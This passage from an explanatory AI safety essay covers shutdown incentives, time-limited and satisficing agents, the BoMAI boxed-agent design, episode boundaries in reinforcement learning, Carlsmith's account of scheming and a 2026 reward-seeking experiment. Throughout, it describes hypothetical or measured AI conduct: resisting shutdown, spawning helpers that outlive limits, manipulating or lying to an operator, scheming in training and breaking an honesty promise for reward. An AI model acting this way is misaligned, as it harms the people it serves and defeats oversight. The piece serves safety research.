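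The corrective reward is also unstable. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent could delete it without changing its expected reward, so the agent has no reason to preserve it. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of $R'$, which would probably leave the behaviour unchanged. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple version of the same idea for a shutdown button. When the agent reaches the button, it receives a reward equal to whatever it would lose by stopping there. The agent may still avoid situations where someone could press the button, and it may create agents that don't accept shutdown.

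### Using a timer with a hard cap

A timer works only if the agent is motivated to avoid the penalty for running past the deadline. If the laundry robot has learned the wrong goal or misjudges the time, Dalrymple's penalty may have no effect, but a hard cap, such as a power supply that cuts out at step 600, still stops it. The cap works whatever the robot's motives are, as long as the robot can't disable the power supply or move to another machine. A robot with a working timer has no reason to try, because running past the deadline would lose it points.

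Designers who want both need the cap to take effect after the penalty does. If the cap takes effect at step 600 and counts as shutdown, the robot never incurs the penalty and has no reason to stop by itself. A cap at step 610 still leaves the robot a reason to stop on time, and ends the run ten seconds later if it doesn't.

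## A broomstick told to finish by one o'clock

A timer or a hard cap limits how long an agent works, but an agent can do a great deal in an hour, so some AI safety researchers want to limit its goal as well. *Task (AI goal)*, an article on the reference site Arbital, defines a task as a goal that an agent can meet in full using limited space, time and effort. Making as many paperclips as possible isn't a task, because the agent could always make another. Soares's *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI* gives a similar definition but separately lists a limit on how far an agent can fulfil the goal.

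### Why a deadline doesn't limit effort

In the Disney film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and it keeps fetching water until the workshop floods. Arbital's version adds a deadline. The broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by one o'clock, and 0 otherwise. This looks like a task, with one cauldron, a set time and a maximum score of 1.

The broomstick maximises its expected score, which here is the probability that the cauldron is full. Cromwell's rule in statistics warns against giving any factual claim a probability of exactly zero or one. The broomstick's camera may be faulty, or its memory may be wrong. Soares (2017) adds in *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* that the cauldron may have a leak. The broomstick therefore pours another bucket, because doing so makes success slightly more likely.

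Suppose the broomstick starts at noon and pours one bucket a minute. At 12:20 the cauldron looks full, and the broomstick is 99% sure it is. If each extra bucket halves the remaining doubt, the first raises the expected score by 0.005, the second by 0.0025, and so on. Pouring more water doesn't lower the score, so the broomstick pours 40 more buckets by one o'clock, for a total gain of just under 0.01.

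The deadline keeps the flood to 40 buckets only because this broomstick is slow. If it could build a copy of itself in five minutes, and each copy could do the same, there would be 256 broomsticks by one o'clock. A shutdown timer like Dalrymple's would give them a reason to stop then, but it wouldn't change what they did before that.

Designers could penalize effort. At 0.001 points per bucket, the broomstick would pour three extra buckets and stop, because a fourth would raise its expected score by only about 0.0006. But the penalty has to cover every kind of effort, or the broomstick can stop pouring and spend the rest of the hour diverting a river. Soares separates two faults. The first is that Mickey's scoring rule leaves out things he cares about, such as a dry workshop and bystanders' lives. The second is that the broomstick pushes its expected score as high as it can. Penalties fix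 the omissions one at a time, but each remaining omission is dangerous because the broomstick always has something to gain from more effort.

### Accepting a good enough plan

The cauldron score already has a satisficing element, since no outcome beats a full cauldron, but the broomstick still maximises the probability of filling it. Arbital's remedy is to have the broomstick accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. Pouring 20 buckets and stopping has a 99% chance, so the broomstick can choose that plan, and adding a twenty-first bucket wouldn't make it any more acceptable.

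*Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers changing the score instead. If the score only rose more slowly after a satisfactory result, the agent would keep maximising, so the paper suggests a score that falls once the agent has received enough reward. The broomstick, for example, could lose points for overfilling. That would end the flood, but a maximiser would probably keep measuring the water level for the remaining 40 minutes.

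The 95% rule still allows wasteful plans such as flooding the workshop, which also fills the cauldron with high probability, so the broomstick needs another way to choose. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) studies agents that aim for an expected result inside a target range. A range of 95% to 99.5% would exclude flooding the workshop every time. But a broomstick that flooded it 97% of the time and did nothing otherwise would still be inside the range, so the upper limit isn't enough by itself. The agents in the paper also use performance and safety criteria to choose among acceptable options.

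The same paper mentions quantilizers, which rank the actions in some base distribution by expected result and pick at random from the top few percent. If one in a million plans in that distribution floods the workshop, a broomstick that picks from the top 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing such a plan on each run.

Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) raises a problem for agents that can rewrite themselves. A maximiser generally achieves at least as high an expected score as a satisficer, so a satisficer can reach its target by becoming a maximiser. It may do this if rewriting itself is easier than working out a detailed plan.

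In an example from the comments on Armstrong's post, Sally wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips from a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, which she can refuse in order to get 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected prize is 8.5. She can meet her target only by rewriting herself as a maximiser, because she would then refuse the 9 and get 10, which raises her expected prize to 9.

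Sally has this problem because she judges each choice separately. If she judged whole plans and kept to the one she picked, she could decide at the start to refuse the 9. Arbital's broomstick judges whole plans, so it doesn't need to rewrite itself, but the 95% rule would still let it. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, concludes that a satisficer is not "reflectively stable", because its standard doesn't limit how hard it or its helpers may optimise. One commenter on Armstrong's post considers helpers the main danger, because they may carry on after the satisficer has what it wanted.

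Jemal Young replies that there is no empirical evidence so far that agents become maximisers to reduce uncertainty, and that models trained to be helpful do stop. This is a fair point about current models, but it applies less to an agent built to compare expected scores, the kind Arbital describes.

The broomstick's score also doesn't count anything that happens after one o'clock. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an agent fills the cauldron using a self-replicating robot, which then floods inhabited areas. Yudkowsky wants plans to be "abortable", meaning that people can quickly turn them into plans with little impact. If an agent is building nanomachines when someone presses the abort button, the nanomachines have to switch off too.

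Telling the agent to minimise its side effects could bring the original problem back. It might freeze everything within reach, or alter people's brains so they don't notice what it has done. Yudkowsky prefers "mild optimization", in which the agent does the job with a fairly small footprint and then stops, but he lists this as an open problem. The limits would also have to apply inside the agent. Arbital gives the example of a subprocess that tries to improve memory efficiency as far as possible, even though the agent's main goal is a task.

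### Planning with a moving horizon

The broomstick's one o'clock deadline gets closer as it works. Designers can also limit an agent's foresight by having it plan a fixed number of steps ahead and make a new plan of the same length at every step, so the end of the plan never gets closer. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) uses this method to keep an agent's calculations finite. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) treats it as a safety feature in an agent that plans $N$ steps ahead but acts forever.

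Holtman expects three benefits. The agent won't develop new capabilities that would take more than $N$ steps to be worth the effort, which makes it easier to oversee. Mistakes in how its reward function values the distant future have no immediate effect on safety. And in an all-out conflict, people could exploit the agent's short-sightedness.

However, an agent with no fixed end can postpone a reward forever. Suppose a prize is worth 1 point at step 1 and grows by 1 for each step the agent leaves it. The agent can take it only once. If the run ends after step 10, the agent takes the prize at step 10 and gets 10 points. Now suppose the agent has no fixed end and always plans three steps, including the current one. At step 1 it plans to take the prize at step 3. At step 2 its plan extends to step 4, so it plans to take the prize then. It never takes the prize, because it postpones again at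 every step.

In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give a similar example, in which an agent with a two-step horizon gets zero reward forever. They prove that an agent is sure to keep to its plans only if the relative weights of future steps never change. With a fixed end at step 10, steps 3 and 4 always count equally. With a moving three-step horizon, step 4 doesn't count when the agent is at step 1, but counts as much as step 3 once the agent reaches step 2.

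Among weightings that depend only on how far away a reward is, only the ordinary discount factor passes this test. With a factor of 0.99, the agent takes the growing prize at step 99 or 100, which are equally good. Hutter (2006) shows in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* that an agent with neither a discount nor an end postpones such a prize forever, like the worker in Hutter's earlier example who never takes a holiday.

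The problem also appears in simulations. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes an agent that collected a small reward at every step while always planning to leave for a larger one, and calls this "eternally procrastinating". But Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth and seldom have serious trouble, presumably because most strategy games don't reward delay like this.

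A moving horizon also keeps the incentive to resist shutdown from fading over time. With a fixed end at step 500, the agent that could give up 20 points to remove a 10% risk of shutdown had a reason to do so only during the first 300 steps. If it always looks 500 steps ahead, it has as much reason to do so at step 10,000 as at step 1.

A separate design in Holtman's 2021 paper puts a hard cap on the number of steps the agent can run, but leaves the cap out of the model the agent uses for planning. The agent therefore has no direct reason to prevent the stop, but it can't prepare for it either. With a cap of 10 steps, it could still be waiting for the prize to grow when the run ended.

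### Chained runs and reward per step

Work too long for one bounded run can be split across several. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an AI that carries out a series of limited orders from people. In the discussion below the article, Paul Christiano objects that people would have to take part in every medium-term or long-term decision, which would quickly become impractical. Operators could instead have software start each run when the last one ends, but the chain of runs might then continue indefinitely, even though each run is bounded.

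Huang (2020), in *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, treats such a chain as one endless process. If $R$ is the total reward from a run and $T$ is its length, Huang proves that

$$\text{reward per step} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R]}{\mathbb{E}[T]}.$$

This is a ratio of two averages. If half the runs earn 10 points in 5 steps and half earn nothing in 15, the chain earns 5 points per 10 steps, or 0.5 per step. Averaging the two rates, 2 and 0, would give 1, which is too high because the bad runs take up more of the steps.

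Dividing by length can change which policy is best. Suppose the coding agent repairs a bug in its first 5 steps, for 10 points, and can then earn 1 point per step by tidying the code. Each run has a cap of 20 steps. If the agent maximises the total for a single run, it continues to the cap and earns 25 points. If it maximises reward per step over the chain, and each new run offers a fresh bug, it compares these options:

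| When the run ends | Points per run | Points per step | Points in 20 steps of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| After step 5 | 10 | 2 | 40 |
| After step 20 | 25 | 1.25 | 25 |

The agent should restart after step 5, because tidying earns less than the chain's average. Stopping therefore has a value, much like the score for a forced end in the shortest-path problems, even though the designers never added a reward for it. This value depends on how quickly the next run starts. If each restart took more than 5 idle steps, continuing to the cap would be better.

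The difference disappears if the agent can't change the length of its runs. *Optimistic Q-learning for average reward and episodic reinforcement learning* (2024) shows that when every run lasts exactly $H$ steps, the best reward per step is the best total for a run divided by $H$. If an agent finishes early, designers could get this result by making it wait until step 20 before the next run begins. Without such a rule, run lengths can change a lot. In one of Huang's experiments, the average run of a simulated hopping robot became seven times longer during training.

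Making every run the same length doesn't remove the incentive to invest in later runs. Suppose the coding agent can skip one repair, losing 10 points, to write a script that adds 1 point to every later run. An agent that cares only about the current run has no reason to write the script. In an endless chain of 5-step runs, the script raises the average from 2 points per step to 2.2, which outweighs any one-time loss.

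The same applies when an operator is about to shut down the chain. An agent that maximises the total for its current run can lose at most 25 points, but one that maximises the chain's long-run average would give up any finite number of points to keep the chain going, despite the cap on each run.

Huang's definition excludes both cases because it requires every run to start in the same way, whatever happened before. To meet that requirement, designers would have to restore the agent's notes, files and memory, stop every process it had started, and undo any other change that could affect the next run. The operator's opinion of the agent also carries over if the operator uses it to decide whether to start another run. Fixing the number of runs in advance would remove that influence. If the agent learns between runs, its training must not credit one run with rewards from later runs. Dalrymple's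 plan for chained runs has the same requirement.

A complete reset would defeat the purpose of most chains, since the next run usually needs the work done so far. Designers can instead give the chain its own fixed end. The script takes 10 later runs to save as much effort as it took to write, so if designers allow 40 runs in total, an agent planning for the whole chain has no reason to write it near the end.

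It also matters whether the limit applies to runs or steps. With 40 runs, the agent does best by using all 20 steps of each, for 1,000 points. With 200 steps in total and free restarts, it does best by restarting after every repair, which earns 400 points, compared with 250 for using all 20 steps of each run.

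## A boxed agent whose episode ends when the door opens

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed a theoretical agent called BoMAI ("Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence") that remembers every earlier episode but values only the reward of the current one. It builds on Hutter's AIXI, which they expect would eventually seize control of its own reward. If an agent earns points when someone presses a key, it can earn the most by taking over the key and neutralising anyone who might interfere. BoMAI is meant to have no incentive to seek that kind of power.

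### The room and the door

BoMAI's computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode has a fixed number of steps and a time limit. The operator can leave early by pressing a button, but the software completes the episode before the door opens, giving a reward of 0 for every remaining step. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, and the door then locks again.

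No information may leave the room while the door is shut. In the proposed design, the operator sits in a glass box surrounded by two layers of near-vacuum and two of concrete, and types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure, though Cohen and colleagues consider the operator's job much safer than coal mining.

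### Why the agent needs both limits

Suppose an episode has 100 steps and honest work earns 0.6 points per step, or 60 in total. Suppose also that the agent could take control of its reward by acting on the outside world for 30 steps. It would earn nothing during those steps and 1 point per step afterwards.

With the episode limit but no sealed room, taking control earns 70 points, which is more than honest work earns. Episodes of fewer than 75 steps would remove this motive only if the agent can't find a quicker plan.

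If the room is sealed but the agent values all future episodes, it can use one episode to persuade the operator to rig the computer after leaving. The agent loses at most 60 points by doing this and gains 40 in each later episode, so two later episodes more than make up for the loss.

With both limits, neither plan works. The operator can't do anything outside until the door opens, and by then the episode's rewards are fixed. The agent doesn't count any rewards it might gain later.

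A guaranteed end therefore removes the agent's motive to influence the outside world only if that world can no longer affect its reward by the time the episode ends. Dalrymple's laundry robot has a firm deadline but no barrier between the outside world and its reward, so it may still gain by protecting itself from interference.

The timing of the reward also matters. If the operator tested BoMAI's answer outside the box for a week before scoring the episode, the agent would have a reason to influence what happened that week.

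### Prediction, planning and the mentor

BoMAI starts with an enormous set of world-models, which are programs that predict the operator's replies and rewards. Each has an initial weight, and Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the models that predict well. At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks the model with the most weight and follows the plan that earns the most reward by the end of the episode, according to that model. BoMAI values only the current episode because its designers defined it that way. Training a neural network might not produce the same property.

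BoMAI also has to learn about actions it wouldn't choose itself, so it sometimes lets a human mentor, separate from the operator, choose the actions for a whole episode. Cohen explained the need for a mentor in the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), Cohen's Alignment Forum post about an earlier version of the design. An agent curious enough to explore by itself would have to try killing everyone to check that this wasn't "a weird cheat code".

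The probability that the mentor takes over episode $i$ is

$$p_i = \min\{1,\ \eta\, G_i\},$$

where $G_i$ is the amount of information BoMAI expects to gain from watching the mentor and $\eta$ is a constant. The expected information gain from the episode is at least $p_i G_i$, which is at least $p_i^2/\eta$. BoMAI starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can gain only a finite amount of information, and the expected sum of all the $p_i^2$ must be finite. The probability of calling the mentor therefore falls to zero, although the calls may never stop completely. If $p_i$ were $1/i$, for example, the mentor would take about 7 of the first 1,000 episodes and 14 of the first million.

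The first main result is that BoMAI eventually does at least as well as the mentor. With probability one, for any margin, its expected reward falls short of the mentor's by more than that margin in only finitely many episodes. If BoMAI's chosen model were wrong about the mentor's episodes, BoMAI would expect to learn from them and would keep calling the mentor. Its own episodes correct its predictions about its own plans. Eventually it predicts both the mentor's episodes and its own accurately, and it chooses the plan with the highest predicted reward.

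The proof assumes that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the candidates from the start. The candidates must therefore include an exact simulation of the world, which makes BoMAI impossible to run in practice. Cohen and colleagues expect that BoMAI would far surpass the mentor, but they don't prove this.

### Two models that always agree

The argument about the door assumes that BoMAI correctly models where its reward comes from. Suppose model A says the reward is the number the operator enters, while model B says it is the number stored in the computer's memory, including any later changes. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the two models have always made the same predictions, so no evidence has favoured either. But an agent that plans with model B has a reason to trick the operator into starting something outside that later alters the memory. A more secure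 door won't remove that reason, because the agent expects the alteration to happen after the operator leaves.

Cohen and colleagues address this through the initial weights. Each world-model runs on an imaginary computer with two memories. One has a limited number of cells, $\ell$, and the other is unlimited but can be used only between episodes. Model A can hold the outside world fixed during an episode and update it afterwards. In model B, the episode's rewards depend on outside events, so the model has to compute those events in the small memory during the episode. Each model's initial weight includes a factor of $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, so models that need more of the small memory start with less weight.

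Suppose model B would be twice as likely as model A without this penalty but needs ten more cells. With $\beta = 1/2$, the penalty divides model B's relative weight by 1,024, so model A becomes 512 times as likely. This ratio doesn't change as long as the two models make the same predictions.

The second main result is that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only models that Cohen and colleagues call "benign" approaches one. In a benign model, the episode's rewards don't depend on any outside events that the agent's actions in that episode have influenced. An agent that plans with a benign model has no reason to seek power outside the room, which is what "unambitious" means here.

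The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more of the small memory than a perfectly accurate one. As preliminary evidence for the memory assumption, Cohen and colleagues looked at successful learning programs for ten simulated control tasks. Programs for tasks with more variables generally used larger neural networks. But the programs for two walking tasks, each with 24 variables, used layers of 400 and 1,600 units, so the number of variables isn't the only factor. The comparison also doesn't test whether modelling a room and its surroundings takes more memory than modelling the room alone, which is what the assumption requires.

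David Krueger pointed out in the forum discussion that the operator thinks about the outside world when choosing what to type, so a model may need to simulate some outside events to predict the operator. Cohen replied that the operator will imagine only part of what an accurate model has to track. They were discussing an earlier assumption about computing time, but the same doubt applies to memory.

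### Before the limit

The second result doesn't bound the number of episodes before BoMAI uses only benign models. BoMAI could plan with a dangerous model any finite number of times first, and one disaster might be enough. A smaller $\beta$ makes it more likely that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models, but it also lowers the initial weight of the true model, so BoMAI may need more evidence before adopting it.

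One commenter argued that a similar guarantee would hold even without the special weights. Each time BoMAI acted on a false belief about its memory and didn't get the predicted reward, that belief would lose weight, so BoMAI could make only finitely many such attempts. Cohen answered that the design was meant to reach the same result without any dangerous attempts. The commenter doubted that it would, because many other false beliefs could cause similar trouble.

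Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument for the period before the limit. BoMAI should learn early that it gets no more reward once the door opens, and the mentor can demonstrate this repeatedly. That belief is enough to make outside plans pointless, and it is much easier to learn than the detailed knowledge of the outside world that a dangerous plan would need. This seems plausible for ordinary learning, but the forum discussion raised a stranger possibility.

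Wei Dai, a commenter thanked in the paper, suggested that the best-predicting program might contain a simulated intelligence with its own goals. It could predict accurately until BoMAI relied on it, then give false predictions that led BoMAI to manipulate the operator. For one early version of the weights, Cohen put the chance that such programs would dominate at about one in five. Cohen has since changed the weights twice, but the published theorem still applies only in the limit, as the number of episodes goes to infinity.

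### Answers that only have to convince

The operator sets the reward before leaving, so BoMAI is rewarded for convincing answers, and correctness helps only as far as the operator can recognise it. Christiano considered this the main practical weakness, since anyone who relied on such a system would quickly fall behind people with less restricted AI advisers.

Cohen suggested sending in a cancer researcher to ask for a research proposal. The researcher would test the proposal outside, return with a better understanding of why it failed, and ask for another. The test results would improve the researcher's judgement without changing the reward for the episode that produced the proposal.

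BoMAI has no reason to resist shutdown by acting outside the room, but because opening the door ends the episode, it does have a reason to keep the operator inside. In Wei Dai's example, an operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, BoMAI earns more reward by saying no, because a yes would send the operator out of the room. In a 100-step episode at 0.6 points per step, a truthful answer at step 10 would leave BoMAI with 6 points instead of 60. Wei Dai proposed letting the operator give a single reward for the whole episode at any time, and Cohen agreed that this was possible. The operator could then give full reward for a truthful answer before leaving for the hospital.

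*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes two variants meant to produce correct answers. In one, two agents in the room argue opposite sides of a yes-or-no question, and both lose if the door opens before they finish. This relies on false arguments being harder to sustain against an intelligent opponent.

The other variant rewards the agent for making the operator's predictions more accurate. At the end of an episode, the operator reads a description of an event and enters the probability that it will happen. A log later records whether it did.

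Normally this would reopen the channel, because the score depends on events after the episode. To prevent that, the agent predicts the log with a separate model that ignores the agent's actions, so the agent sees no way to rig the results. Containment then depends partly on the agent's beliefs as well as on the room. The room is still necessary, because otherwise the agent could gain by replacing the operator with a better forecaster. Cohen had noted on the forum that a similar design had a drawback. If an operator asked how to cure cancer, the agent might talk about economics instead, because that would do more to improve the operator's predictions.

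### What leaves the room

When the door opens, the operator takes BoMAI's ideas into the outside world. Wei Dai expected BoMAI to manipulate the operator into giving it the maximum reward if it could, and Cohen agreed that the design doesn't protect the operator from this. He suggested adding a second person who watches for signs of manipulation and can end the episode.

One commenter thought that making the operator harder to fool would make the system less safe. The commenter argued that BoMAI is harmless mainly because fooling the operator is the easiest way to get maximum reward, and that if this became harder, breaking out of the room would become more attractive. Cohen replied that the safety comes from the room, and that the design would be unsafe if BoMAI could break out.

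Even a secure room doesn't stop the operator from carrying harmful ideas out. Wei Dai worried that BoMAI might talk the operator into a worldview that calls for generosity towards it, and that the operator would then spread this worldview to others. Cohen answered that BoMAI wouldn't choose ideas for their effects outside the room, so a catastrophe would have to be an accident. This makes a catastrophe less likely than if BoMAI were aiming for one. But an idea that persuades the operator is also more likely than most to persuade other people, so its spread wouldn't be purely a matter of chance.

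BoMAI could also threaten to cause harm outside unless the operator gives it the maximum reward. It would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards, because it doesn't care what happens outside. Cohen and colleagues respond that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, so the operator can defeat the threat by doing nothing. This defence works against an open threat, but an operator BoMAI has fooled may not know which actions to avoid.

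## What agents learn from training in short episodes

Unlike the designers of BoMAI, developers who train a neural network can't specify that it optimizes only for the current episode. They run the agent many times, score what it does, and adjust the network's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If every training run ends after 100 steps, the agent could learn to optimize for those 100 steps or for a much longer future. Which one it learns depends partly on how the training software treats the last step.

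### True end or interruption

Many training methods keep an estimate of each state's value, meaning the discounted reward the agent can expect from there on. After each step, the software moves this estimate towards a target, which is the reward $r$ the agent has just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, $s'$. When a time limit stops the run, there are two ways to calculate the last target, as *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* sets out:

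$$y = r \ \text{ (true end)}, \qquad y = r + g\,\hat v(s') \ \text{ (interruption)}.$$

No further reward is possible after an episode truly ends. An interruption happens in a task that has no time limit, and the software stops the run only so that the agent can start again somewhere else and get more varied experience.

In a 100-step run with a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the target at the last step is 1 if the episode truly ends there. If the run is only interrupted, the next state has a value of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, so the target is $1 + 0.99 \times 100 = 100$. The gap is smaller at the first step, where the targets are about 63 and 100.

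The agent has never experienced step 101, so the other 99 points come from its own estimates. Suppose every step looks the same to the agent and its estimate starts at zero. Successive updates raise the estimate to 1, then 1.99, then 2.97, and after 500 updates it is above 99. Each update extends the estimate one step further into the future, and the length of the training runs doesn't limit how far ahead it can extend.

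When researchers treated the time limit as a true end and let a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper see the time remaining, it learned to throw itself forward in the last moments to gain distance, which would have made it fall if the episode had continued. When they treated the limit as an interruption, training in episodes of only 200 steps produced a robot that could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

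A true end can also make an agent take more risks as time runs out. In another test from the same paper, a car is stuck in a queue and scores only if it reaches an exit in time. Staying in the queue moves it forward with a 50% chance per step. Overtaking works 80% of the time, but has a 10% chance of a collision, which ends the run. The car should overtake if it is one place from the exit with one step left, but with plenty of time it should stay in the queue, which will almost certainly get it there. An agent that could observe the time left learned to adjust its driving accordingly.

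If the software treats the limit as a true end but doesn't tell the agent how much time is left, the agent gets contradictory targets for what seems to be the same state. In the 100-step example, one visit in 100 has a target of 1 and the others have a target of $1 + 0.99v$. The estimate $v$ settles where $v = 1 + 0.99 \times 0.99v$, at about 50. The agent learns as if each step carried an extra 1% chance of a power cut, so it doesn't learn to prepare for the end or to ignore it.

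### Cut-off runs of language-model agents

Some training methods for language-model agents add an estimate of future reward, called a value estimate, and some don't. *CO-GRAFT* (Selvendran, 2026) analyses agents that search for information before answering a question, with a fixed limit on searches per task. Some of the agents were trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which normally keeps a value estimate, so its users have to choose whether to treat the end of an episode as a true end or an interruption. Others were trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no value estimate and instead runs the agent several times on the same task and compares each run's score with the group's average.

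GRPO does not add an estimate of future reward after a forced end, so the objective counts only reward from the run itself. What the agent learns about the limit depends on how designers score unfinished runs. Suppose two of four runs succeed and score 1, one gives a wrong answer and scores 0, and one reaches the limit without an answer. If the unfinished run also scores 0, the average is 0.5, and training discourages running out of time as much as it discourages a wrong answer. If the designers leave the unfinished run out, the average is two thirds, and training gives the agent no direct reason to finish before the limit.

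Neither choice fixes the agent's goal, though. The scoring determines which behaviour training reinforces, and several different goals can produce the same behaviour.

### Two meanings of "episode"

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes two senses of "episode". The "intuitive episode" is whatever unit designers find natural, such as one game of chess or one conversation with a user. The "incentivized episode" is the span of time after an action over which training directly pressures the model to care about the consequences. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, this span can't exceed six months, because nothing that happens after 1 July can affect the model's parameters.

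Carlsmith describes an experiment by Krueger and colleagues in which each day counts as an episode. An agent can defect by taking 1 point for itself or cooperate by giving 10 points to the next day's agent. Defecting always earns one more point that day, and simple policy-gradient methods, which reinforce actions according to the reward in the same episode, learn to defect.

Q-learning, which keeps a running average of the reward that followed each action, sometimes learns to cooperate. An agent that has been cooperating for a long time earns 10 points a day. If it then defects two days in a row, it earns 11 points and then 1, averaging 6. Cooperation therefore has the higher recorded average, although defecting earns one point more than cooperating on any given day. With some settings, the agents cooperated almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm was supposed to ignore rewards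 from later days.

Selection among agents can have the same effect. Suppose developers train 1,000 agents on 100 games of StarCraft each and keep the one that does best in the last game. This favours agents that sacrifice earlier games to do well in the last, even if the training algorithm treats each game as a separate episode. Carlsmith expects this kind of selection to be weaker in many cases than directly adjusting an agent's parameters. But designers who call each game an episode can't assume that training rewards only results within that game.

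Rewards based on predictions complicate the definition of the incentivized episode. Suppose a model acts, a person immediately predicts how many gold coins the action will eventually bring in, and the model's reward depends on this prediction. Training then favours actions that are predicted to have good long-term consequences, before those consequences occur. Carlsmith doesn't count the predicted period as part of the incentivized episode, since the consequences themselves don't affect training, but points out that developers could produce long-term planners this way.

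The estimate that follows an interruption is a prediction of this kind. In the 100-step example, nothing after step 100 can affect training, so the incentivized episode still ends there. But the estimate rewards the agent for being in a good position when the run stops. Besides shortening the runs, designers who want an agent with no stake in later events would therefore have to treat the time limit as a true end and check whether the reward depends on any other predictions.

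### The ten-minute gold coins

Even if training rewards nothing beyond the episode, the model's goal can extend beyond it. Carlsmith imagines developers who train a model to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. The model might learn the goal of collecting coins within the ten minutes, or of collecting as many as possible over all time. If training never forces a choice between coins now and coins later, both goals can earn the same reward. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem also starts from the premise that different goals can be consistent with the same reward.

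The difference could matter once the developers deploy the model, even with a hard cap of ten minutes. A model with the longer goal might spend its last minute starting another program that continues to collect coins, which a model with the shorter goal would have no reason to do.

Carlsmith's main argument for expecting goals that extend beyond the episode is that goals don't have time limits by default. A model that learns to solve maths problems in five minutes may have the goal of getting the problem solved, and that goal needn't expire when the five minutes are up. Humans are a loose analogy. Evolution has been running for only a few billion years, so it can't have selected people for the effects of their actions a trillion years ahead, yet some people try to influence events that far in the future.

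A model may also not measure time as its developers do, which Carlsmith thinks makes goals that outlast the episode more likely. It might learn that it has 100 clicks to complete a task, or a certain number of steps in a simulation. It is unclear how such a limit would translate into hours or days in the outside world, particularly if a user can take a week to reply between two steps.

Longer-term goals might also emerge when a model tries to make sense of its own motives. Training could leave it with a jumble of habits that favour coins, and on reflection it could conclude that it really wants as many coins as possible over all time. Carlsmith is sceptical of relying on this explanation. Many people do demanding intellectual work without systematising their values, and others reflect on their values and still choose short-term goals.

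However, a goal that extends beyond the episode can lower the model's score. The maths model might calculate that the best way to get a hard problem solved eventually is to spend its five minutes writing a letter urging people to work on it. It would then solve nothing within the episode, so training would make this behaviour less likely. A goal can also stay within the episode without mentioning time. For example, the goal of giving an honest answer need not concern anything that happens after the model answers.

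Developers can search for goals that extend past the end of the episode. They could offer the coin collector a choice between 5 coins now and 50 coins after the ten minutes, then penalise it for taking the 50. Carlsmith considers this a real reason for optimism, as long as the model doesn't yet understand that it is in training. Once it does, a model that wants coins over all time may take the 5 to keep the developers from changing its goal, in which case it is never penalised.

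At that stage, a longer-term goal can improve the model's score. Carlsmith calls a model a schemer if it does well in training in order to keep its goal and pursue it with more power later. If scheming earns more reward than the model's current motives do, training might lengthen its goal for that reason alone. A separate uncertainty is whether small adjustments to the parameters, each improving the score, could turn an ordinary model into a schemer.

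Carlsmith considered a goal-directed model, somewhat above human level, that understands its situation and has had standard training on varied, long, real-world tasks. He put the chance of substantial scheming by such a model at about 25%, and thought that training on shorter tasks might lower the risk. Shorter tasks wouldn't make the model harmless, because a model that wants only the current episode's reward may still deceive people to get it, especially if the episode is long.

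### What the reward-seeking experiment measured

A model that understands its training can aim directly for a high score. It might do so because the score is its final goal, or because a high score protects some longer-term goal. Experiments in 2026 tested whether models aim for the score at all.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. To measure this, they trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They then compared how the two copies behaved on the same task.

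They used training instead of a message in the prompt because the invented preferences were often implausible and a capable model might recognise a stated preference as a test. Some models did treat such messages as traps and chose whatever they predicted the evaluators wanted.

The models included copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete the work only by breaking that promise.

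| Stage of the o3 run | Broke the promise when taught that the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when taught that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. The comparison between the two sets of documents is more informative than either rate alone. At the early stage, both sets made promise-breaking much rarer, probably because all the documents drew attention to honesty.

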